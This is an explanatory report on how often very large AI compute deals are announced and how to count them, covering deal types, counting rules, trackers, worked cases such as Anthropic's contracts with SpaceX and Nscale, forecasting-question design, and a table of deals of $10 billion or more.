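# How often very large AI compute deals happen, and how large they are

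## What is a large AI compute deal, and what is a base rate?

An AI compute deal is an agreement that gives one party computing capacity for artificial intelligence. The capacity may be the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the buildings and electricity those chips need, or both. The main buyers are the laboratories that develop the leading models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their largest contracts run for years and cost tens of billions of dollars, sometimes more than a hundred billion. In November 2026 Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The industry often measures computing capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, because electrical power is easier to compare than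 a mix of chip models.

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting point. For example, to predict whether another $50 billion compute deal will happen before the summer, a forecaster can first count how many happened in the past year and then consider what is different now.

### Why laboratories reserve capacity years ahead

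OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI laboratories, rely on cloud partners that own virtually all of the computing capacity they use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates chip use. The laboratories' needs are also growing very fast. OpenAI's capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

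Providers don't keep that much capacity idle for customers who might need it at short notice. Power is the main bottleneck for new sites, and the largest take several years to build out, as CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject* describes. Buyers also compete for the same sites and chips. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

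The other reason is financial: suppliers often need a signed contract before they can build. A developer can rarely pay for a large data centre itself, and lenders want to see a tenant first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, while it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compares these figures and argues that the tenant's promise to pay lets the other companies finance the construction.

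The laboratory takes a risk in return. It commits to capacity well before it knows the demand, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little notice. Kahn (2026) examines this mismatch at length in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Deals are useful to forecasters because they are often the first public sign of computers that will start running a year or more later. A forecast of deals is therefore also an early, rough forecast of computing power. Epoch AI treats the growth of compute as the key physical trend behind progress in frontier AI, and doubts that the recent pace can last without dramatic economic change. If growth does slow, a drop in new deals might show it before any count of installed chips could. Lenders, chip makers and power companies have a narrower interest in deals, as a source of future business.

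### The parties and the four kinds of deal

This section uses one contract as its example. In August 2026 Anthropic, an AI laboratory, agreed to rent computing power from Nscale, a London company that an Australian bitcoin miner had spun out two years earlier. Nscale is a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, like CoreWeave and Lambda. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell the same service on a larger scale. Nvidia is the chip maker. A site developer finds the land, secures the power and puts up the buildings. Nscale took on that job itself when it acquired the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Lenders supply, or will have to supply, most of the money for projects like this one.

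Companies often fill several of these roles at once. Nvidia sells chips to Nscale, owns shares in it and supports about $860 million of its lease obligations, according to 李's Chinese-language article on Nscale's plan to list its shares, *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Google rents computers to Anthropic, has invested in it, buys its models and competes with it.

Compute deals come in four kinds. They differ in what the buyer receives and in who ends up owning the chips.

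| Kind of deal | What the buyer gets | Who owns the chips | Who provides the building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud contract | Working computers, reached over a network | The cloud company or its financiers | The cloud company or its landlord |
| Chip purchase | Chips or complete servers | The buyer | The buyer, who must own or rent space |
| Chip lease | Use of particular chips for a fixed term | The leasing company | The laboratory or a partner, by separate arrangement |
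| Data centre lease | A building with power and cooling | The tenant, or whoever leases chips to it | The landlord |

The Nscale agreement and Anthropic's large agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud contracts. A chip purchase is in principle the simplest kind of deal, because the buyer pays for the chips and owns them.

Chip leases usually go through a new company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company created only for this deal borrows the money, buys Google's custom AI chips (TPUs), and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, supports part of the debt by covering some of the risk that the used chips will sell for less than planned. Broadcom has also agreed to lend up to $42 billion, through notes that pay Anthropic's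 chip rent, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Data centre leases last longer than chip leases because a building and its power connection outlast several generations of chips. Global Data Center Hub found terms of up to 20 years for power in Anthropic's filing, four times the length of its chip leases.

Three other kinds of announcement carry similar dollar figures and are easy to count by mistake. One is an equity investment, which buys a share of a company and delivers no computers. For example, Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that the Norwegian group Aker put $285 million of cash and land into Nscale for a 9.3% stake, which gave Nscale money to build with. One announcement can include both an investment and a compute deal. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia said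 they would invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists all three in a single entry. They total up to $45 billion, but only the $30 billion commitment is a compute deal.

A company's own capital spending is also different from a compute deal. When Amazon builds a data centre for its general business, it acquires capacity, but no second party has promised to use or pay for it. A multi-party building programme, such as OpenAI's Stargate, is a plan by several companies to build at several sites over years, and it may or may not lead to individual compute deals. 李 reports that OpenAI withdrew in April 2026 from the Stargate projects it had planned with Nscale in Norway and Britain, and that Microsoft took over the Norwegian one.

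### The stages of a deal

Deals for the Monarch campus have already gone through most of the stages a deal can reach, though with different customers. On March 17, 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW there. A letter of intent states that the parties plan to make a deal, usually without binding them to it. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*, Microsoft withdrew after a review of its data centres and power needs, and talks between Google and Nscale also ended without a deal.

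Anthropic then took about a third of that power under a signed contract. Even then, the details became public in pieces. Aker, a large shareholder in Nscale, confirmed a contract of about $45 billion in a regulatory announcement, but only an unnamed source told Reuters who the customer was, as Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* noted at the time. Nscale named Anthropic in its share prospectus of September 18. There it valued the contract at up to $44.6 billion and disclosed that nobody had yet committed the financing, according to Rijo (2026), *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*. Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to keep the capacity running to an agreed standard.

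Delivery comes next, and it lags far behind signing. Of the $103.4 billion of customer contracts that Nscale reported at the end of August, about $2.6 billion, or 2.5%, was active, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Payment generally follows delivery. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the hyperscalers earn the money only as they build, power and hand over each block of capacity.

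The campus has gone back to the first stage. In October, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Nscale and Anthropic were in talks about a new deal, again worth about $45 billion. Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026) reproduces the report. These events count as one deal between Nscale and Anthropic if we count signed contracts, but as two if we count every report of a $45 billion deal between them.

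### What the dollar figure measures

The first press accounts of the Nscale contract gave three measures of its size: $45 billion, six years and 460 megawatts (0.46 GW), with service starting in late 2027. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, repeats these figures from CNBC's sources and adds that Nscale would not confirm them.

- Total value: $45 billion.
- Yearly average: $45 billion ÷ 6 years = $7.5 billion a year.
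- Cost per gigawatt per year: $7.5 billion ÷ 0.46 GW ≈ $16.3 billion.

Using the slightly lower total in Nscale's prospectus changes the last figure only slightly, to about $16.2 billion. 22V Research (2026) gives about $16 million per megawatt per year for the Nscale and Lambda deals, which equals $16 billion per gigawatt per year. This agreement provides less support than it appears to, because 22V Research may well have started from the same press reports.

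The 460 megawatts is a larger source of uncertainty. Power figures can refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI allows for the whole site to draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much as the equipment. If 460 megawatts were the whole site and the ratio were 1.3, the computers would draw about 354 megawatts, and each gigawatt of working equipment would cost about $21 billion a year.

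The yearly average matters most when contracts differ in length. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also owns AI data centres. The fee is reduced in the first two months. The 35 full-price months come to $43.75 billion, almost the same total as the Nscale contract, but Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, twice the yearly rate of the Nscale contract.

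The headline value of a deal is the dollar figure in the announcement or the first press report, and it is often a maximum over many years. The minimum commitment is the amount the buyer must pay over the contract even if it uses less. These can differ widely, as they did in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX. Willison (2026) quotes the SpaceX filing that disclosed the agreement, which let either party leave on 90 days' notice. On the May terms, Anthropic's firm commitment at any moment was roughly three months of fees, or $3.75 billion at the full price, while the total was more than ten times as large.

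Many of the big cloud contracts are much firmer. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, which Sean calls a true-up. A take-or-pay term requires the buyer to pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Newsquawk's *Anthropic to lease Nscale data centre for USD 45bln* compares the new compute contracts to older ones in energy and commodities, where suppliers have long used take-or-pay terms. A buyer may still be free to cancel capacity that the supplier fails to deliver.

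### Counting deals

A base rate needs a rule for what counts, a period, and a count. If N events satisfy the rule during a period of length T, then

base rate = N ÷ T.

The division is trivial and the choices before it are not. Here is an invented record of ten signed deals over 24 months.

| Month | 2 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
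| Total value ($ billion) | 12 | 40 | 15 | 60 | 11 | 35 | 150 | 25 | 45 | 14 |

Three size thresholds and two periods give six different base rates.

| Deals of at least | All 24 months | Last 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 10 deals, 0.42 a month | 5 deals, 0.83 a month |
| $30 billion | 5 deals, 0.21 a month | 3 deals, 0.50 a month |
| $100 billion | 1 deal, 0.04 a month | 1 deal, 0.17 a month |

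The highest rate is twenty times the lowest, though all of them are correct. The threshold usually follows from the question, so a forecast about $30 billion deals needs the middle row. Choosing the period takes judgement. In a growing market, a short period better reflects current conditions, but it contains fewer deals, so each one affects the rate more. Removing one deal from the last six months of the middle row lowers the six-month rate from 0.50 to 0.33 a month, but the 24-month rate only from 0.21 to 0.17. In the bottom row, both rates are based on the same single deal, and one is four times the other only because the periods differ in length.

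Measuring size per year instead of in total can also change the count. Suppose the $60 billion deal runs for 12 years and the $35 billion deal for three. A threshold of $10 billion a year would include the smaller deal, at $11.7 billion a year, and exclude the larger one, at $5 billion. The rule must also specify which stage of a deal counts and whether an enlarged contract is a new deal.

A base rate's reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. For a question about Anthropic's next contract with a neocloud, the closest class is Anthropic's earlier neocloud contracts, but there are only a handful, including 2026 contracts with CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale. Counting every large contract by any AI laboratory gives more cases and a steadier rate, but it also includes agreements with Amazon and Google, which can pay for a data centre in ways that Nscale, with $140.6 million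 of revenue in the first half of 2026, cannot.

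## Which records exist, and what should count as one deal?

Companies do not report their compute deals to any central register, so journalists and analysts keep lists. Reuters' *List of Major AI Infrastructure Deals to Meet Booming Demand* (2026) is one edition of a list that the news agency reissues after big announcements. Fierce Network, a telecoms trade publication, published its *Encyclopedia of AI deals* in 2025. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (September 2026) adds up Anthropic's contracts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) summarises the newsletter AIStockWire's own ledger of signed contracts.

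| Record | What it includes | How it values a deal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | Large AI, cloud and chip deals of every kind, including takeovers and investments | The figure in the first report | Many later changes to deals already on the list |
| Fierce Network | A similar mix, plus preliminary agreements and spending plans | The announced dollars or gigawatts | Everything after November 2025 |
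| The Information | Anthropic's compute deals over 11 months | A combined total in dollars | All other buyers |
| AIStockWire | Signed compute contracts, with data centre leases in a separate table | Face value, with "up to" amounts at their maximum | Cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts |

Counting every row in Reuters' or Fierce Network's list as a deal gives far too high a total. Five of the eight deals attributed to OpenAI in the opening line of Reuters' April 2026 edition are compute deals. The other three are Disney's investment in OpenAI, an investment that Amazon was still considering, and the Stargate building programme. The share is lower in Reuters' December 30 edition, *From OpenAI to Nvidia, firms channel billions into AI infrastructure* (2025), where 11 of the 25 entries are compute deals, including one described as still in talks. Fierce Network arranges its entries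 by company, so the same deal can appear under each party, as Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud does.

Old entries also go out of date or disappear. On September 23, 2025, Reuters (2025) listed talks between the cloud company Oracle and Meta, the owner of Facebook, about a $20 billion contract. Oracle confirmed the deal in October, as Fierce Network notes, but the April 2026 edition still listed the two companies as in talks. That edition also gives CoreWeave's business with OpenAI at its original $11.9 billion, although two expansions had nearly doubled it. Amazon's $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI was first on the list in early November 2025, as reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI To Meta*, but was gone by the end of December. Anyone counting deals therefore needs to check every edition, since the latest is not the most complete.

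AIStockWire's ledger comes closest to a usable record, because it includes only signed contracts and values them all the same way. Its evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Readers can check the Anthropic rows against the company's IPO filings, which give minimum spending and cancellation terms. OpenAI has made no public filing, so AIStockWire relied on suppliers' filings and company announcements. It found no statement of whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its $730.4 billion in contracts.

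The Information's tally is harder to check, since only subscribers can see how it reaches its total. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, by 龙, relays a Reuters report that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put infrastructure spending over the next decade at no less than $518 billion. That is almost the same as The Information's total, but the two could cover different contracts. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) lists The Information's figure alongside $750 billion for OpenAI. AIStockWire's figure for OpenAI two months later is about $20 billion lower. OpenAI may have cut a contract in between, but differences in what each record includes could explain the gap equally well.

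A smaller tracker, BitcoinMiningStock's table of data centre and AI cloud contracts, is the easiest to check because each row links to the press release, securities filing or investor presentation behind it. The table has separate columns for megawatts, total revenue and length in years, and a note on any unusual terms.

### Rules for the awkward cases

A base rate should count only one kind of event. For forecasting demand, the most useful event is a new signed commitment to supply computing capacity to the company that will use it, and most of the rules for counting deals follow from that definition.

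A deal counts once, when the parties sign it, at the signed value. Reports of talks don't count, however detailed they are. The deal between Oracle and Meta therefore counts as one event in October 2025, even though the press had reported the same $20 billion a month earlier.

A record should include both the date a deal was signed and the date it became public. OpenAI signed a contract worth more than $300 billion with Oracle in July 2025, but the public learned of it in September. A forecast of announcements should use the September date, because forecasters could not have scored the deal before it was public, while a study of how fast laboratories buy compute should use the July date. The choice matters more with filings, because one document can reveal several deals at once. In October 2026, AIStockWire traced $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic had signed or amended since June.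 Dating such contracts by disclosure would bunch them in the month of the filing. If a company has already announced a deal without a price, a later filing that gives the price should update the existing record rather than count as a second deal.

An expansion is a new event, but its size is only the amount added. For example, in April 2026 CoreWeave announced "an expanded agreement" to provide Meta with $21 billion of cloud capacity, after a $14 billion agreement the previous September. Based on Reuters' wording, the $21 billion could be either the amount added or the new total. If it is the total, the addition is $7 billion. Where the wording is ambiguous, the lower figure should stand until a company document settles it.

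"Up to" amounts pose a similar problem, but here the higher figure is the practical choice. Announcements usually give the maximum and seldom the minimum, so a record limited to minimum commitments would have almost no entries from before Anthropic's filings. The maximum should be marked as such, with the minimum beside it where one is known, because the gap can be very large. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or come with termination rights. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027.

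Some of the largest announcements give gigawatts and no price. It is tempting to convert them, but the rate depends heavily on what the buyer gets:

- The chip maker AMD agreed to sell Meta 6 GW of chips for up to $60 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt.
- AMD also agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW, and its chief executive spoke of "well over $100 billion in revenue". That is at least $16.7 billion per gigawatt.
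- Nscale's contract with Anthropic works out at about $98 billion per gigawatt, because it covers six years of buildings, power and operation as well as chips.

OpenAI's 10 GW agreement with Broadcom has no published price. It would be worth $100 billion at Meta's price per gigawatt and nearly $1 trillion at Nscale's. Deals like this should be counted separately, in gigawatts, and added to the dollar count only when one of the parties gives a price. The dollar count can include AMD's figure for its OpenAI deal, with a note that it is the seller's forecast. It should exclude the $100 billion in Nvidia's 10 GW agreement with OpenAI, because that is an equity investment.

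### Counting the same capacity twice

A single data centre can lead to three announcements: the landlord's lease to a neocloud, the neocloud's cloud contract with a laboratory, and the laboratory's new capacity. Suppose the lease is worth $10 billion and the cloud contract $35 billion. Adding them gives $45 billion, but this counts the rent twice, because the neocloud pays it out of the $35 billion it receives from the laboratory.

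Chip orders create the same overlap. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Stargate. Fierce Network lists both that order and OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, which also appeared to be for Stargate sites. OpenAI's payments cover any of those chips used to fulfill the contract.

The rule is to count the contract closest to the company that will use the computers, and to record the leases and chip orders behind it as parts of the same deal. AIStockWire does roughly this by leaving $201 billion of signed data centre leases out of its $1.57 trillion total. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) does the opposite in its charts of installed and planned chips, assigning them to the owner or operator and listing renters separately. That suits a count of hardware, which has one owner at a time, but counting by user is better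 for measuring demand because a laboratory can rent from several owners.

AIStockWire's method may still count some capacity twice. Its ledger lists Microsoft as a supplier, with about $300 billion of contracts, and as a buyer, with $70.9 billion. If Microsoft passes some of the capacity it rents on to OpenAI, that capacity appears in both figures. This could add at most $70.9 billion, or 4.5% of the total.

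The count should also exclude guarantees. Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion agreement to buy any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to customers. If CoreWeave finds other customers, their contracts will cover the same computers, so including the guarantee would count those computers twice.

Linked contracts can also fail together. In November 2026, the analyst Patience noted that Anthropic had gained the right to end a $34.9 billion cloud contract with Lambda after Lambda missed a deadline for a lease. A record that counted the lease and the cloud contract as separate deals could count one failure twice.

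### One deal or several: two worked cases

CoreWeave and OpenAI signed three agreements in 2025, for up to $11.9 billion in March, up to $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September. Fierce Network puts the total at about $22.4 billion. If each agreement counts as a separate deal, two exceed $5 billion, one exceeds $10 billion and none exceeds $20 billion, even though the combined total passed $20 billion in September. Recording each new running total as a separate deal would be a serious mistake, because the entries of $11.9 billion, $15.9 billion and $22.4 billion would add up to $50.2 billion, more than twice what OpenAI agreed to pay.

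SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is harder, because the public saw it in stages and never saw the amount of each signing.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 6 | Anthropic would use all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 300 megawatts | Not given |
| May 20 | Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, for capacity at two sites | About $45 billion |
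| Late September | A confidential prospectus showed a larger agreement | Up to $84.5 billion |
| October 26 | The fee would reach about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery | Up to $120.5 billion |

Anthropic announced its computing deal with SpaceX on May 6. According to Verdict, it then extended the deal to a second site, Colossus II. On May 20, SpaceX gave a single price for both sites in its IPO filing, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) accordingly called it an expanded deal. Since nobody has published a separate price for each site, the two May signings have to count as one event, with the May 6 announcement date and the May 20 price.

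The later steps added about $40 billion and $36 billion. Anthropic wrote in its October filing that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX since May, so either step may combine several smaller signings. Without separate amounts, the best available option is to count each step as one event, which gives three events above $30 billion and none above $100 billion.

Part of the growth may also come from a longer term. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that, at the new monthly fee, Anthropic's spending would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029, some months after the original end date. Either the term is longer or Anthropic will not spend the full amount. The yearly rate, which avoids this ambiguity, rose from $15 billion to about $37 billion.

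The choice of method changes the results for both cases:

| Treatment of enlargements | CoreWeave–OpenAI: events of $10 billion or more | SpaceX–Anthropic: events of $30 billion or more | SpaceX–Anthropic: events of $100 billion or more | Combined value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each addition is an event | 1 | 3 | 0 | $142.9 billion |
| One contract at its latest total | 1 | 1 | 1 | $142.9 billion |
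| Each new total is an event | 3 | 3 | 1 | About $300 billion |

Counting each addition to a contract as a separate deal is the better default for forecasting the next deal, because it measures new buying and keeps the total correct. But a very large contract built up in pieces then never shows up as a very large deal. The record should therefore also include a running total for each pair of companies, to be used for questions about the size of a whole contract.

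The SpaceX case also shows the risk of relying on one side's documents. On June 1 SpaceX told the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that it did not have to file the Anthropic agreements, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since its June prospectus. Its third-quarter report shows only that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of revenue, which Cape Fear Advisors converted to about $1.68 billion a month. That was more than the May terms allowed for, so a careful reader might have suspected that the deal had grown. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic, which had by then published the new terms itself.

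### What two forecasting questions left open

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price serves as a probability. The user who writes a question normally decides how it resolves. *xAI sells/rents AI compute to external customers by end-2026?* is a Manifold question about whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would start selling computing capacity. An early copy of the page shows a price of 39%.

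The author's long criteria excluded any "collaboration where both parties contribute resources". The author applied this rule in April 2026, after SpaceX, which by then ran xAI's data centres, offered computing power to the coding company Cursor. Some traders thought the offer was enough for a YES, but the author disagreed because SpaceX was going to pay Cursor $10 billion or buy it, and nobody had reported any payment from Cursor to SpaceX.

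Anthropic then announced a deal on May 6 without giving a price. The question's author said it seemed to qualify but waited to see whether Anthropic was just paying cash for compute, and the market price rose to 98.5%. SpaceX's filing two weeks later showed that Anthropic was paying a monthly fee for capacity, which counts as a YES under the written criteria.

A question with a dollar threshold would have been much harder to settle on May 6. Traders' guesses in the comments about the deal's value ranged from $5 billion to $17 billion a year, or $15 billion to $51 billion over three years. A question about $30 billion deals with a May 15 deadline would have closed before anyone could tell whether this deal was big enough. Such questions need a period after the deadline for evidence of the price to come in.

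Some of the xAI criteria also contradict each other. One line counts paid API access to xAI's Grok model, and a later line excludes it. One passage accepts an announced deal with a named company, while another requires proof that the capacity is already available. The criteria provide for a merger between xAI and Tesla, but the seller turned out to be SpaceX, which they mention only as an internal user. These problems mattered little because Anthropic was clearly an outside customer and the capacity came into use quickly. For a slower contract, like Nscale's, the outcome could have depended on whether announcement or availability counted.

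Manifold's *Will any single datacenter PPA ≥1GW be announced by a hyperscaler* concerns power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts to buy electricity, not compute. Counting compute deals raises some of the same problems, and the question handles one of them well by requiring the power to go to a single data centre campus, so a company can't reach 1 GW by adding up several sites. The author also promised to use only public sources and not to trade, and fixed the wording before seeing any prices.

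The 1 GW question still has gaps in its wording. The title asks about hyperscalers, while the criteria also admit neoclouds. The deadline is "before" December 31, 2026 in the title but "on or before" that date in the criteria. There is no start date, so an agreement from before the question opened might qualify. The criteria also don't specify whether two smaller agreements for the same campus count if they pass 1 GW together, or whether a letter of intent is enough. Uncertainty about letters of intent can affect a market's price. In Manifold's question on whether nuclear power deals for AI would reach 15 GW, an automated trader estimated 25% when the market stood near 41%. It assumed that only firm agreements would count, and listed a ruling that letters of intent qualify as something that would change its estimate. The 65% on the 1 GW question reflects even less information about the world,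 since only one person had traded on it.

### A model question

Will a new AI compute deal worth at least $30 billion become public between January 1 and June 30, 2027?

1. A deal is a signed cloud contract, chip purchase, chip lease or data centre lease for AI computing. A signed enlargement of an earlier deal also qualifies. Talks, letters of intent, equity investments, backstops and a company's own capital spending do not.
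2. The value is the total payment over the initial term, with "up to" amounts at their maximum and without renewal options. For a monthly fee, add up the months. For an enlargement, use only the increase over the last public total. If the published wording allows two readings, take the lower one.
3. A deal in gigawatts qualifies only if the buyer or seller gives a price. An investment by one party in the other is not a price.
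4. The first public evidence of the signing must appear within the six months. A deal signed in 2026 qualifies if it was secret until then. A deal that was already public does not, even if its price emerges later.
5. Evidence of the price may arrive until August 31, 2027, which leaves time for most companies to report on their second quarter.
6. A lease or chip order does not qualify if it supplies capacity for a cloud contract that was public before January 1.
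7. The evidence must be a company announcement, a securities filing, or a report by Reuters, Bloomberg or the Financial Times that the parties have signed. The customer may be unnamed. Where sources conflict, the filing prevails.
8. A later cancellation or reduction does not change the answer.

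## How often have very large deals been announced?

In January 2017 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, agreed to buy at least $400 million of Google's cloud services a year for five years, or $2 billion in total. Fortune (2017) found the contract in Snap's filing for its stock market listing. A few days later Snap amended the filing to add a five-year, $1 billion commitment to Amazon, and GeekWire described Snap as an emerging major user of public cloud services.

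The known $10 billion contracts came from the US government. In October 2019, Microsoft won a ten-year Pentagon cloud contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion (Harney 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon*). The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported then that some analysts had thought it might be the largest cloud award ever. That year the National Security Agency gave Amazon a contract also worth up to $10 billion (ITPro, *NSA awards secretive $10bn ‘WildandStormy’ cloud contract to AWS*).

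Two awards between 2017 and 2022 is one every three years. The true rate may have been higher, because private companies rarely publish their cloud contracts, and Snap did so only because it was selling shares. But the reaction to JEDI suggests that few other contracts were that large. All of these were general cloud contracts, so they serve only as a comparison for AI compute deals.

### Deals of $10 billion or more

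The table covers January 2023 to December 5, 2026, and includes only signed deals. It dates each deal by when it first became public and values each enlargement of a deal at the amount added. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

| Date public | Buyer | Supplier | Headline value ($ billion) | Term | Capacity | Source of the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to 11.9 | 5 years | – | Company statement |
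| August 2025 | Meta | Google | More than 10 | 6 years | – | Press report |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Nebius | 17.4 | 5 years | – | Company statement |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Oracle | About 300 | About 5 years | – | Press report, later acknowledged |
| September 2025 | Meta | CoreWeave | 14 | – | – | Company statement |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | AMD | Well over 100 (seller's forecast) | – | 6 GW | Company statement |
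| October 2025 | Meta | Oracle | 20 | – | – | Company statement |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Google | "Tens of billions" | – | Up to 1 million chips | Company statement |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft | 250 | – | – | Company statement |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Amazon | 38 | – | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Company statement |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Microsoft | 30 | – | Up to 1 GW | Company statement |
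| January 2026 | OpenAI | Cerebras | About 20 | – | – | Calculated from a ledger |
| February 2026 | Meta | AMD | Up to 60 | – | 6 GW | Press report |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Amazon | About 100 added | – | – | Calculated from a ledger |
| April 6, 2026 | Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 161 | 5 years | About 3.5 GW | Filing, October 2026 |
| April 20, 2026 | Anthropic | Amazon | More than 100 | 10 years | Up to 5 GW | Company statement, later a filing |
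| May 6, 2026 | Anthropic | SpaceX | About 45 | To May 2029 | More than 0.3 GW at the first site | Filing, May 20 |
| About July 2026 | Anthropic | AMD | More than 20 | – | 2 GW | Filing, October 2026 |
| August 4, 2026 | Anthropic | Volta | 10 | 6 years | – | Press report |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Nscale | About 45 | 6 years | 0.46 GW | Filing |
| August 31, 2026 | Anthropic | Lambda | 35 | – | – | Press report, later a filing |
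| Late September 2026 | Anthropic | SpaceX | About 40 added | – | – | Press report of a draft filing |
| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic | SpaceX | About 36 added | To 2029 | – | Filing |

Fierce Network and successive editions of Reuters' list supply most of the 2025 rows. Because these trackers were built around the deals of 2025, the lack of rows before March 2025 is weak evidence that nobody signed a $10 billion deal in 2023 or 2024.

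The amounts in two OpenAI rows were calculated by subtraction. AIStockWire reports that Amazon has $248 billion of contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic's minimum is $110 billion, which leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, $100 billion more than it had agreed to in November 2025. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras total $42.4 billion, of which $22.4 billion is with CoreWeave, so about $20 billion is with Cerebras. The ledger summary doesn't date either contract, so the table uses the months of the companies' own announcements. The Cerebras contract may have reached $20 billion in more than one step.

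The agreement between Anthropic, Google and Broadcom required the most judgement. The companies gave no dollar figure on April 6, and InterCapital's comparison of Anthropic's suppliers later in the year still listed the value as undisclosed. Anthropic then disclosed in its prospectus five-year equipment leases worth $161 billion with Broadcom (정, 2026, *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약*). Those leases are the closest figure to a price for the April agreement, though some of them may belong to other chip orders. Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum with Google has no separate row because it may cover the same agreement or the one from October 2025.

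For the AMD row, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) similarly mentioned AMD's 2 GW for Anthropic on August 4, but the figure of more than $20 billion came from the October prospectus. The month given in the row, July, is an estimate.

The table narrowly excludes two enlarged deals. CoreWeave's enlarged agreement with Meta in April 2026 may have added only $7 billion. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft rose from $30 billion to $44.9 billion, but it may have done so in smaller steps. According to 정's summary, the October 26 filing put Anthropic's combined minimum commitment to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $269.4 billion. A week later it was $276.2 billion. On November 12, ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026) reported a further $4.3 billion for Microsoft.

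AIStockWire's totals also give a rough idea of how much the table is missing. They show Microsoft buying $70.9 billion of capacity, of which the table has only the $17.4 billion from Nebius. Meta has up to $44 billion of contracts with no matching row, and buyers other than the four largest have about $32 billion. If each of those contracts were worth exactly $10 billion, the table would be missing 12 deals. The totals leave room for one missing deal above $50 billion and none above $100 billion. However, AIStockWire's totals are also incomplete. Its Oracle total comes entirely from OpenAI, so it leaves out Oracle's $20 billion contract with Meta.

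### Large deals without a price

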